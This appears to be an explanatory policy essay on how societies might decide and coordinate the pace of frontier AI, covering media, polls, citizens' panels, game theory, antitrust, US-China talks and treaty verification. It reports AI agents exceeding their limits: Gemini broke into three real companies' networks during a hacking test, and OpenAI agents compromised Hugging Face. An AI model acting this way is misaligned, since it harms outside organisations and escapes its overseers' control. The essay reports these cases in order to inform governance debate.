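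Even if every expert accepted Hubinger's figure of 10%, society would still have to decide whether to take the risk. In Bostrom's first calculation, which counts only people alive today, launching superintelligence at once is worthwhile even at a far higher risk. Someone who cares about future generations might refuse at 1%. Researchers can correct people's facts but have no special authority over their values. Global Issues' *‘The science is here’* (2026) reported that Ressa said in July that the risks from AI were already "too high". Any citizen is entitled to make or dispute that judgment.

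The FDA deals with a similar problem when it asks an advisory committee about a new drug. The maker's scientists present their trials and answer questions but do not vote. The committee's members normally have no financial stake in the drug, and the FDA makes the final decision. For Kestrel, the developer's staff could likewise present their tests to independent scientists, who would publish how likely they considered each kind of harm and where they disagreed. Officials who answer to voters would then decide whether the benefits justified the risk.

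## What can the news media and the public contribute?

Voters can judge officials' decisions about Kestrel only if they hear about them, and most will hear about them from the news. Reporters can reveal what a company or an agency has kept quiet. Whether and how heavily they cover an issue also influences how urgently politicians treat it. The way they describe a danger affects how people understand it, sometimes for the worse.

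### Thalidomide and the *Washington Post*

In September 1960 the American company Richardson-Merrell asked the FDA for permission to sell thalidomide, a sedative that pregnant women in Europe were taking for morning sickness, according to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026). Frances Kelsey, a medical officer new to the agency, examined the application. The FDA had to object by a deadline, so Kelsey repeatedly told the company that its safety evidence was incomplete and asked for more. She did not foresee the birth defects. Morton Mintz, the reporter who made her famous, wrote that her story was about a doctor who refused to be hurried, not about "inspired prophesies", in an article partly reprinted in *Morton Mintz, NF ’64*.

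By the end of 1961 it was clear that thalidomide caused severe birth defects, and the company gave up its application. The drug injured more than 10,000 children in 46 countries. Discover's *The Heroine of the FDA* reports an estimated 17 cases in the United States, while Capital & Main reports fewer than 50. Some of the American mothers had taken samples that the company had given to doctors.

Eight months after Germany and Britain withdrew thalidomide, most Americans still knew nothing about it. Scientific American's *Where Did All the Thalidomide Pills Distributed in the U.S. Go?* says that thousands were taking the drug, unaware of the danger to pregnant women. The *Washington Post* then got a tip, and on 15 July 1962 it put Mintz's article on the front page. Newspapers across the country picked up the story.

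The article also revived a stalled bill. Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the drug industry for more than two years, but its lobbying had blocked his proposals. President Kennedy signed the new drug law on 10 October, 87 days after the article appeared. A photograph in University of Chicago Magazine's *Keeping watch* shows him handing Kelsey one of the pens. Mintz's article was not the only cause. That summer Americans also saw pictures of the injured European children and followed the case of Sherri Finkbine, a television presenter who had taken thalidomide and went to Sweden for an abortion.

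The law did not fit the disaster very well. Its best-known requirement was that makers prove a drug effective, but thalidomide was an effective sedative, and Kelsey had kept it off the market using safety powers the FDA already had. Kefauver's hearings had started with drug prices and marketing. The coverage gave Congress a reason to act quickly, but most of the law's contents came from people who already had a bill. This is a good argument for Wiblin's advice to draft AI laws before the next shocking incident.

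### Two sides, unequal evidence

Coverage can also make a safe technology look dangerous. In 1998 Andrew Wakefield and colleagues published a study of 12 children in the medical journal *The Lancet* and suggested that the combined measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine might be linked to autism. Much larger studies found no link, and the journal retracted the paper in 2010.

British journalists covered the dispute heavily in 2002, often quoting a worried parent or Wakefield and then a doctor who said the vaccine was safe. Ian Hargreaves, Justin Lewis and Tammy Speers of Cardiff University studied this coverage and surveyed the public. They found that 53% of people thought the evidence was equally strong on both sides, because both sides got equal coverage. Only 23% knew that most of the evidence favoured the vaccine.

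The share of English two-year-olds who had received the vaccine fell from about 92% in the mid-1990s to 80% in 2003–04. Confirmed measles cases in England and Wales rose from 56 in 1998 to 1,370 in 2008. The press was only partly to blame, since a medical journal had published the study, but the Cardiff survey shows that news reports can each be accurate and still leave people with a false picture.

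This problem is harder for AI reporters because experts do disagree about whether people might lose control of AI, so quoting both sides is often fair. But if testers had repeatedly got past Kestrel's safeguards, an article that gave equal space to the testers and the developer's spokesman would mislead people in the same way.

### How the public learned about Gemini

In May 2026 Google's Gemini model broke into the networks of three companies while the security firm Irregular was testing the model's hacking ability. Irregular had invented a company for Gemini to attack, but a real company had the same name, and someone had left the test system connected to the internet. Gemini guessed passwords until it got into one network. In two other tests it found login details that people had left in public repositories and used them to enter real systems.

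Irregular told Google about Gemini's break-ins at three companies in late July, after reports about OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face. Google informed the companies and the federal authorities but chose not to tell the public. It confirmed the incidents on 18 September, about four months after they happened, and only after questions from the *Wall Street Journal*, according to Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test*.

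Google's reasons were that Gemini had done no damage and had stopped once it identified the systems as real. Google compared the episode to a bug bounty, in which a company pays researchers to find its security holes. The comparison is weak because a company that offers a bounty has invited people to look. We also have only Google's word that Gemini stopped when it should have, and Google did not say which version of Gemini was involved.

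The *Journal*'s reporting helped everyone else see a pattern, though it did not protect the affected companies, which already knew about the hacks. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had already disclosed similar incidents involving Irregular. Four developers having the same problem with the same testing partner is much more informative than one, and a regulator that relied on voluntary disclosure would have known about only three of them.

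The words reporters choose can also affect which remedies people favor. Moon (2026) headlined an article *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, though its summary attributed the incident to a misconfiguration by the testing partner. Readers may want less capable models if they picture an escape, but better testing firms if they picture a badly configured test. Both descriptions are partly right, because Gemini did hack the companies once it could reach the internet. Johnson and Verdicchio, whose paper is discussed in *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), warn that debates about AI risk can confuse the autonomy of machines with the autonomy of the people who build and use them.

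However, reporters can't always alert the public, because they need a source who is willing to talk, and a company's most important decisions may involve only a few people. If nobody had talked to the *Journal*, the public might still not know about the three break-ins.

### Where AI news comes from

A lot of AI news starts with a company's announcement. Brennen, Howard and Nielsen of the Reuters Institute at Oxford examined 760 articles that six British news outlets published in the first eight months of 2018. Nearly 60% were about the industry's products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities.

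That study is old, and coverage changed greatly after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) analysed more than 49,000 sentences from 5,846 English-language news articles from the six months before the launch and the six months after it. Software sorted the sentences by the situations they described, such as somebody being in danger, and researchers then read many of the sentences about danger. Coverage rose about tenfold, experts and political leaders became more prominent in it, and a larger share of it concerned dangers. The method cannot prove that ChatGPT caused these changes, but there is no other very plausible explanation for a tenfold rise.

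Researchers disagree about whether earlier coverage of AI was negative. Garvey and Maskal measured the emotional tone of *New York Times* articles from 1956 to 2018, and of a wider sample from three months in 2017 and 2018, and found no negative bias. Nguyen and Hekman found that coverage in specialist and established outlets became gradually more negative during the 2010s. Tone is a poor guide to quality, since a cheerful article about a faulty safeguard would be worse than a grim one.

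American business outlets publish a large share of the news coverage of AI risks. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compares how outlets in different countries report on these risks. Of its roughly 12,400 articles, 7,983 came from the United States, and seven business outlets, led by Forbes, Fortune and Business Insider, published 39% of the American articles. Business reporters can often find out what a company is doing, as the *Journal* did with Google. But they write largely for investors and managers, who are more likely to ask what a delay costs the company than how it affects a hospital.

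*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) finds that the people who assess AI's risks have made little use of news reports as evidence. They could use them more, to add to a company's own list of dangers, since reporters hear from people the company never consults. But news reports would be a bad way to estimate how common a harm is, because reporters look for what is unusual.

### What people tell pollsters

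Most Americans think AI is moving too fast, and have given pollsters much the same answer all year. Pew Research Center's *Survey on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked whether AI is advancing "too quickly", "too slowly" or "at about the right pace", with "not sure" as a fourth option. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a later poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) gives the answers to that poll. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports a poll in which voters chose between two approaches.

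| Poll | Dates | Sample | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | 12–15 December 2025 | 1,001 registered voters | Careful development to manage risks, about 80%; rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China, about 20% |
| Pew Research Center | 17–23 February 2026 | 5,119 adults | Too quickly, 63%; about right, 19%; too slowly, 2%; not sure, 16% |
| AP-NORC (Labow) | 24–28 September 2026 | 2,140 adults | Too fast, 64%; about right, 27%; too slow, 8% |

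The attack on Hugging Face happened between the Pew and AP-NORC polls, yet the share of people who thought AI was moving too fast hardly changed. The polls are not perfectly comparable, because their wording differed and only Pew's results include a large "not sure" group. Still, most people seem to have made up their minds before the summer's incidents. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* reports that even in August 2023, 72% of American voters wanted to slow AI development and 8% wanted to speed it up. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for stricter rules, commissioned that poll.

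The wording can change the result even within a month. YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Americans thought AI was moving too fast in a poll on 9–11 May, but 65% thought so in a poll with a similar question that began on 29 May. The Fox News question is the least helpful because respondents had to choose between caution and competition with China, and someone might well want development to be both careful and quick.

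Americans are also unusually pessimistic about AI. In a 2026 Ipsos survey cited in The Korea Times' *Mapping AI resistance* (2026), 38% of Americans thought AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 85% of people in China and 80% in India. The fact that most Americans want to slow AI down is therefore weak evidence of what people in other countries want.

### Slower in what way?

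Congress could not tell from the 64% figure which policy to adopt, because people who tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast can want different things. A truck driver in Minnesota told the Associated Press that he worried about self-driving trucks taking his job. A 60-day wait before Kestrel could work on its successor would not protect his job, but a limit on driverless trucks might. Someone who fears that people will lose control of AI might accept driverless trucks but want to stop the next training run.

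About eight in ten Americans told AP-NORC that the government should make keeping AI under human control a very high priority, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Far fewer expect extinction. When YouGov asked whether everyone would die if anybody built superintelligence, 22% agreed and 50% disagreed. In the February poll, 71% thought AI would make their personal information less secure, a problem that slower training would barely affect.

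Some of the public's wishes also conflict. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a survey of 2,051 adults on 16–18 September, which found that Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it. Most also thought the United States must develop it faster than China. A government could do both if China slowed down too, or if the United States were far enough ahead to give up part of its lead. Otherwise it would have to choose, and the poll doesn't show which wish people would give up.

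People also disagree about who should be in charge. The voters Fox News polled were split between the technology industry (28%), state governments (26%) and Congress (24%), and only 11% chose the president. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that 67% of respondents had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively, and about 59% felt the same about companies' ability to develop it responsibly. A politician could use these numbers to argue for or against a new regulator.

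Pollsters could learn more by asking people to choose between specific policies. The survey in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows respondents two proposed rules side by side. One might aim at safety through national law, and the other at innovation through international rules. The researchers vary these features at random, so they can estimate how much each one affects people's choices. Pollsters could use the same method to compare a waiting period with a limit on research chips, telling respondents how many months each might delay a new medicine.

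### Fourteen people and a panel of experts

In 1987 the Danish Board of Technology, which advised Denmark's parliament, began holding consensus conferences to find out what people would think about a question after studying it, whereas a poll records what they think beforehand.

The board chose a technology that politicians would soon have to decide about and recruited a panel of about 14 to 16 people with no professional stake in it. The panel spent two weekends learning the basics, wrote the questions it wanted answered and helped choose the experts. At a public conference lasting three or four days, the experts answered the questions and the panel cross-examined them. The panel then withdrew to write a report that all its members could accept. The experts could correct factual errors in the report but not change its conclusions. Finally, the panel presented the report to the press and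 members of parliament.

Politicians sometimes acted on these reports. Richard Sclove, an American advocate of the method, credits early conferences with influencing the Danish parliament's decisions to leave genetically modified animals out of its first biotechnology research programme and to ban irradiating any food except dry spices. Parliament might have done some of this anyway. Like the US Office of Technology Assessment, the board depended on money from the politicians it advised. It lost its public funding after 2011 and continued as a private foundation.

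Britain has tried something similar with AI. In 2019 the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, and its partners held two five-day citizens' juries of 18 people each. The jurors considered whether an AI system should be as accurate as possible or able to explain its decisions when it could not be both. For diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys to patients, most preferred accuracy. For hiring and criminal justice, they gave explanations at least as much weight. The regulator used these results in its non-binding 2020 guidance, which tells organisations to consider the setting when they decide how to explain an AI decision.

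The organisers of a citizens' assembly usually pick members by lottery so that the group resembles the population. Belgium held an assembly on AI in early 2024, when 60 people met over three weekends to write a vision for AI in Europe. EU negotiators had already agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, so the assembly was too late to influence the most important European law on AI.

### Can organisers steer a panel?

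Many people know little about AI. In June 2026, 36% of Americans thought China was more advanced in developing it and only 12% thought the United States was, according to Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026). Amodei estimates that Chinese models are six to 12 months behind American ones. Respondents might have been thinking of robots or factories, where China is stronger. Someone who wrongly believes America is losing may oppose a delay they would otherwise accept.

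Public ignorance is a stronger objection to polls than to panels, because a panel gives people time to learn. In 2019 James Fishkin and colleagues brought 523 American voters to Texas for a long weekend. The voters read balanced briefings, discussed them in small groups with a moderator and questioned experts. Before the event, 79% of the Republicans wanted to make undocumented immigrants leave before they could apply to live in the country legally. Afterwards 40% did. The views of a control group that stayed at home changed much less. Fishkin has a stake in the success of this kind of event because he invented it, but the size of the change and the control group make the result hard to dismiss.

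A change of opinion doesn't prove that people reasoned well, because the organisers might have pushed them towards it. In a Colorado experiment, Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie put people from liberal Boulder and people from conservative Colorado Springs into separate groups, without moderators or balanced briefings. After discussing subjects such as climate change, the liberal groups became more liberal and most of the conservative groups became more conservative.

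How much a news article influences people seems to depend a lot on whom they talk to afterward. Druckman and Nelson had participants read an article that presented a campaign finance law either as a threat to free speech or as a limit on special interests. The articles influenced people who then talked only with others who had read the same one. When people who had read different articles talked to each other, the influence disappeared.

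Kestrel's developer could probably steer a panel if it wrote the briefing and chose the experts. A public body could make this much harder if it drew the members by lottery, let both the developer and its critics check the briefing, and let the panel call its own witnesses, as the Danes did.

Even a fair panel could not decide on each release, because the Danish procedure takes months to organise. But a panel could settle a question of values in advance, such as how long hospitals should wait for a useful model if the wait halves the risk of a serious attack. The 64% who think AI is moving too fast have not answered that question. The AI agency could then use the panel's answer for every model it reviewed, if the government had promised beforehand to follow it or explain publicly why not.

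## Can competing companies and countries slow down together?

Suppose a citizens' panel decides that Kestrel's successor should wait a year, and Kestrel's developer agrees. The developer will still want to know whether its competitors will wait too. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that companies and countries can each slow only their own work.

### Two games

In this example, two developers must each choose whether to slow down or race, without knowing what the other will do. Each number is a measure of how good an outcome is for one developer, counting profit, safety and anything else that developer cares about.

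| A developer's choice | Its payoff if the rival slows | Its payoff if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow, in either game | 3 | 1 |
| Race, in the first game | 4 | 2 |
| Race, in the second game | 2.5 | 2 |

In the first game, a developer does better by racing whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival slows down, and 2 instead of 1 if the rival races. So both developers race and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each by slowing down. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Trusting the rival to slow down doesn't help, because a developer gets the most by racing while its rival slows down.

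In the second game, a lone racer gets only 2.5 because racing might make it lose control of its own system. Each developer now does best by copying the other. If p is the chance that the rival slows, slowing is worth 3p + (1 − p) and racing is worth 2.5p + 2(1 − p). Slowing is at least as good when p is two thirds or more. A developer that wants to slow down should therefore still race if it thinks there is a 60% chance that its rival will slow.

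Slowing down together is harder with more rivals. If each of four rivals has an independent 90% chance of slowing, the chance that all four slow is 66%.

Inspections could help. Suppose inspectors have some chance of catching a racer early enough for the other developer to start racing again, in which case both end up with 2. The table shows how confident a developer must be that its rival will slow down for slowing down to be the better choice.

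| Chance of catching a racer in time | First game | Second game |
|---|---|---|
| None | Racing is always better | 67% |
| 50% | 100% | 40% |
| 80% | 25% | 18% |
| 95% | 5% | 5% |

Good inspections protect a developer that slows down and remove most of the gain from cheating, so slowing down can make sense even in the first game. But these figures apply only if the developer that slowed down can catch up after being cheated. If a few months of secret racing produced a permanent lead, detecting the cheating afterwards would help little.

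Which game fits AI depends partly on what the players believe. President Trump said in Ireland, "Whoever wins AI, wins," according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* Someone who believes that is playing the first game and sees a payoff far above 4 for racing alone. Amodei and Altman say that racing could end badly for everybody, which sounds like the second game.

The second game seems to fit the most dangerous work better. OpenAI's agents compromised parts of OpenAI's own systems as well as Hugging Face's, so the company taking the risk was also a victim. The first game fits work like a slightly better coding assistant well, because the danger is small and a company that races ahead alone gets the customers. An agreement that covered only the most dangerous work would therefore be easier to keep than one that slowed everything.

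The two sides may also face different incentives. The New Indian Express describes a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute in which, under some conditions, the leader pauses while the trailing side races to overtake it. In that model, the trailing side stops racing when it comes to see a catastrophe as worse, but reducing its supply of chips doesn't stop it.

### An agreement between companies

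In his September essay, Amodei proposed that frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Embedded evaluators would be the inspectors.

Dario Amodei's rivals responded warmly. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was right but the details still needed work. Others in the industry replied that companies should get the engineering right instead of slowing down. It was easy for his rivals to agree, because nobody had proposed a specific limit that would have delayed anyone's next model.

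In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett propose a scheme for developers to pause together. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses some of its work and tells the other developers, who pause related work too. They resume once they have adequate safeguards. In one version, a single auditor tests every developer's models, which would make it harder to hide a bad result.

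An agreement between companies to slow down could break American antitrust law. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and when competitors agree to restrict output, courts usually condemn the agreement without asking whether it did any good. Executives can go to prison for up to ten years, and customers can sue for three times their losses. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to train no new frontier model before June, a prosecutor could call it a plan to restrict output.

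Good intentions are a weak defence under American antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered a professional society's rule that stopped engineers from competing on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous structures. The court rejected this argument because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is good, and only Congress can decide otherwise.

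The law has good reason to be strict about agreements to hold back technology, because they can harm the public. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of agreeing to delay equipment that reduced pollution, and they settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the arrangement.

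AI companies have several lawful ways to coordinate, some of which would slow development much more than others:

- They can jointly ask Congress for a law that slows all of them. Antitrust law generally protects joint lobbying, and obeying a law is not a conspiracy.
- Congress can exempt a defined agreement from antitrust law.
- Under the Defense Production Act, the president can approve voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, which gives the companies a defence against antitrust claims. The government used this power in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies.
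- The companies can describe their plan to the Justice Department, which will say whether it intends to sue. Its answer doesn't stop customers from suing.
- They can share information about incidents and agree on common tests without agreeing when to train or release anything. This is much safer legally, but it slows nobody directly.

The first option, regulating all the American frontier companies, is the best because it would also bind a company that refused to cooperate. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* quotes a passage in which Amodei agrees that this would be the most effective way to pace them. The antitrust problem arises mainly because he also wants the companies to act while they wait for Congress.

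Critics suspect his motives. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. *The American Conservative* predicts a cartel that would protect established companies from new competitors. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow.

It is reasonable to suspect that companies asking for an antitrust exemption to slow down together are protecting their profits, since postponing training could save them billions of dollars while customers kept paying for existing models. An exemption should therefore end on a fixed date, forbid discussion of prices or customers, and require a government official to attend the meetings. If the companies still wanted the exemption on those terms, it would be harder to argue that their request was a ruse.

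### Trump, Xi and the incident channel

Trump rejected a slowdown within three days of Amodei's essay and called fear of AI a "hoax". China's reaction was also hostile, with the state-run *Global Times*, as quoted by Alberto, describing the proposal as an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". The complaint has some basis, because Amodei called for both an agreement with China and tighter controls on its access to chips in the same essay.

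Even so, the two governments were already talking about safety. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September. The talks produced a proposal for each country to notify the other of AI incidents that threaten national security, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). Later that week, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed in Washington to set up a channel for these notifications and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue".

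The White House did not say when the planned US-China channel for AI incidents would open, which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to disclose, according to InfoCom. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo suggests that one reason to use it could be an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country. He adds that both governments would first need to make their companies report serious incidents.

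That would require a change in the United States, which has no general federal duty of this kind. The FRONTIER Act would create one, and without it American officials might have nothing to report.

On 10 November Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. In Washington the next day, Trump announced that they would set up "joint guardrails" on AI because the technology might be "too super". He gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

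Bessent also said the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement after the talks included this agreement. Neither government has explained how anyone would check it. The Chinese account of the meeting promised, in general terms, more cooperation on AI.

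None of this slows AI development. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship allows. Still, in about two months Trump went from calling the danger a hoax to promising joint guardrails. If the preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute is right, shared accident reports could eventually matter more than they seem to now, by convincing both governments that racing is more dangerous than they thought. The next test comes in mid-December, when Trump and Xi are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami.

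### What inspectors could check

Amodei suggests that democratic and authoritarian countries start with narrow agreements and work up to more ambitious ones. He considers a full global pause unlikely because it would be extremely hard to verify. The four levels would require different kinds of inspection:

| Agreement | What inspectors would have to check | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| No AI help with biological weapons | Whether each country's models refuse dangerous requests | Secret military models |
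| Tests before release for hacking, biological and alignment risks | Whether developers ran the tests properly and released the model they had tested | Models can behave differently in tests |
| A speed limit on recursive self-improvement | How much AI contributes to research, and how fast | The evidence is inside the laboratories |
| A full pause | Whether anyone is training a frontier model | The same chips also serve customers |

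Chips are the easiest place to start. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the advanced AI chips sold outside China, so an agreement could require it to record who buys each chip. Inspectors could then visit data centres and count the chips. A data centre large enough for frontier training is also hard to hide, because it can use as much electricity as a city, and satellites can see its buildings and cooling equipment.

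Inspectors can't tell from a chip count whether the chips are training a model or serving customers, so they would need other methods too. They could have the chips save occasional snapshots of a model's weights, then repeat a short stretch of the training to check that the company's records were accurate. They could also limit the connections between groups of chips, since pre-training requires chips to exchange far more data than serving customers does.

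These methods would work less well for reinforcement learning, because a model attempting tasks looks a lot like one in ordinary use and needs less communication between chips. Inspectors would also struggle to detect a better training method worked out on a small cluster, or a model copied onto a few hard drives. And the access they needed might let them steal the companies' secrets.

Earlier arms-control agreements avoided such problems by restricting only activities that each side could observe. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, where they were much harder to detect from a distance. Amodei compares his proposed speed limit to the SALT agreements of the 1970s, which capped missile launchers. Each side could count the other's launchers by satellite, but satellites can't measure how fast an AI model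 is improving its successor.

### The missile treaty of 1987

The treaty that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in December 1987 is a more encouraging example. It banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and the two countries destroyed 2,692 of them by 1991. Inspectors from each country could visit the other's missile sites at short notice, and up to 30 could stay permanently outside one of the other's missile factories.

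The inspectors also faced a problem similar to telling AI training from ordinary use. The Soviet Union could keep its SS-25 missile, whose first stage looked very similar to that of the banned SS-20. The treaty therefore let American inspectors scan large containers leaving the Soviet factory at Votkinsk. So rivals can accept very intrusive inspections, and engineers can sometimes build a tool to distinguish what an agreement allows from what it forbids.

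But missiles are large, only governments owned them, and they can't be copied as computer files the way AI models can. The ban was also total, so a single missile was proof of cheating. Inspectors enforcing a limit on the pace of AI research would have to measure how fast the permitted research was going. Both countries also kept thousands of other nuclear weapons, so a few hidden missiles would not have given either one a decisive advantage, whereas a developer that secretly trained a much stronger model might gain a lead that nobody could reverse.

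The inspections lasted only until 2001. The United States later accused Russia of testing a banned missile, which Russia denied, and withdrew from the treaty in 2019. An AI agreement would need inspections for as long as its limits lasted, and inspectors would need new methods as the technology changed.

### Would slowing down hand the lead to China?

Amodei estimates that Chinese models are six to 12 months behind American ones. If Chinese developers carried on as before, a six-week delay would use up 12% to 23% of that lead. The extra year or two he would like for safety research is one to four times as long as the lead. So the United States could pause briefly without China's agreement and stay ahead, but a pause of a year or more would risk losing the lead.

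This calculation probably overstates how fast China would catch up, because some Chinese developers have learned from American models through distillation and would have less to copy if those models stopped improving. Estimates based on released models also miss the stronger ones that companies use internally, such as those that have sped up Anthropic's research. On the other hand, when AI speeds up research, losing six months could hurt the United States more than it would have a few years ago.

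A slowdown doesn't have to affect everything that makes an AI lead valuable. A country that uses a slightly weaker model well may benefit more than one that barely uses the best model. But this does little to reassure an official who mainly worries about a military or hacking advantage.

The United States could also begin with its own companies. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that starting with domestic rules may be good, although the group's earlier plan put international coordination first. American inspectors could then learn which inspection methods work before anyone asks China to accept them. This order is sensible as long as the domestic delay is much shorter than the US lead over China.

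### Chips and trust

Export controls could preserve America's lead over China while American companies slow down. The best AI chip that Chinese companies can buy with a licence is Nvidia's second-tier H200. The Commerce Department used its export powers against Fable 5 in June, and on 16 November it tightened restrictions on Chinese companies renting advanced chips in data centres abroad.

It's hard to tell how much the controls achieve. Bessent says China has ordered few H200s because it is trying to make its own chips, and its chips are "probably many years behind". He has an interest in saying that American policy works. If he is right, the controls keep China short of computing power for now but also encourage it to build a supply chain that outsiders can't monitor. Trump made a similar point when he said that if the United States would not sell China chips, "they'll make them themselves".

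The controls can also damage the trust that an agreement needs. The week Trump and Xi met, China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures against the latest restrictions, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The Indian Express reports that Amodei believes widening the lead over the next three to five years would leave more room to negotiate limits later. But he also thinks dangerously capable agents could arrive within six to 12 months, so by his own estimates, negotiations might start years too late.

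One way to reconcile the two policies would be for the United States to offer China chips in exchange for inspections. It would sell chips only for approved data centres that inspectors from both countries could visit. The deal would require American officials to accept China having more computing power, and Chinese officials to accept foreigners in their data centres. The United States would also need to allow inspections of its own data centres, or China would have little reason to agree.

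### Models that nobody can recall

Even a well-verified agreement between the leading companies would not cover models whose weights are already public. If the best open-weight models still trail the best closed ones by about a year, a longer pause at the frontier would do little to delay a free equivalent of Kestrel unless it also applied to developers who publish weights.

Many of those developers are Chinese. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Beijing is using open-source AI to seek influence abroad, so it would give up some of that influence if it agreed to keep the strongest models private. But the Chinese government also has reason to worry about models that anyone can use to attack a Chinese bank or hospital. Both countries might accept a ban on publishing the weights of models above a certain level of hacking ability, and any breach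 would be public immediately.

Open weights also make racing less rewarding. A company that races to sell a better model may have only about a year before people can download something similar for free, which brings its payoff closer to the 2.5 in the second game than the 4 in the first. This doesn't apply if the company can use that year to build a successor nobody else can match.
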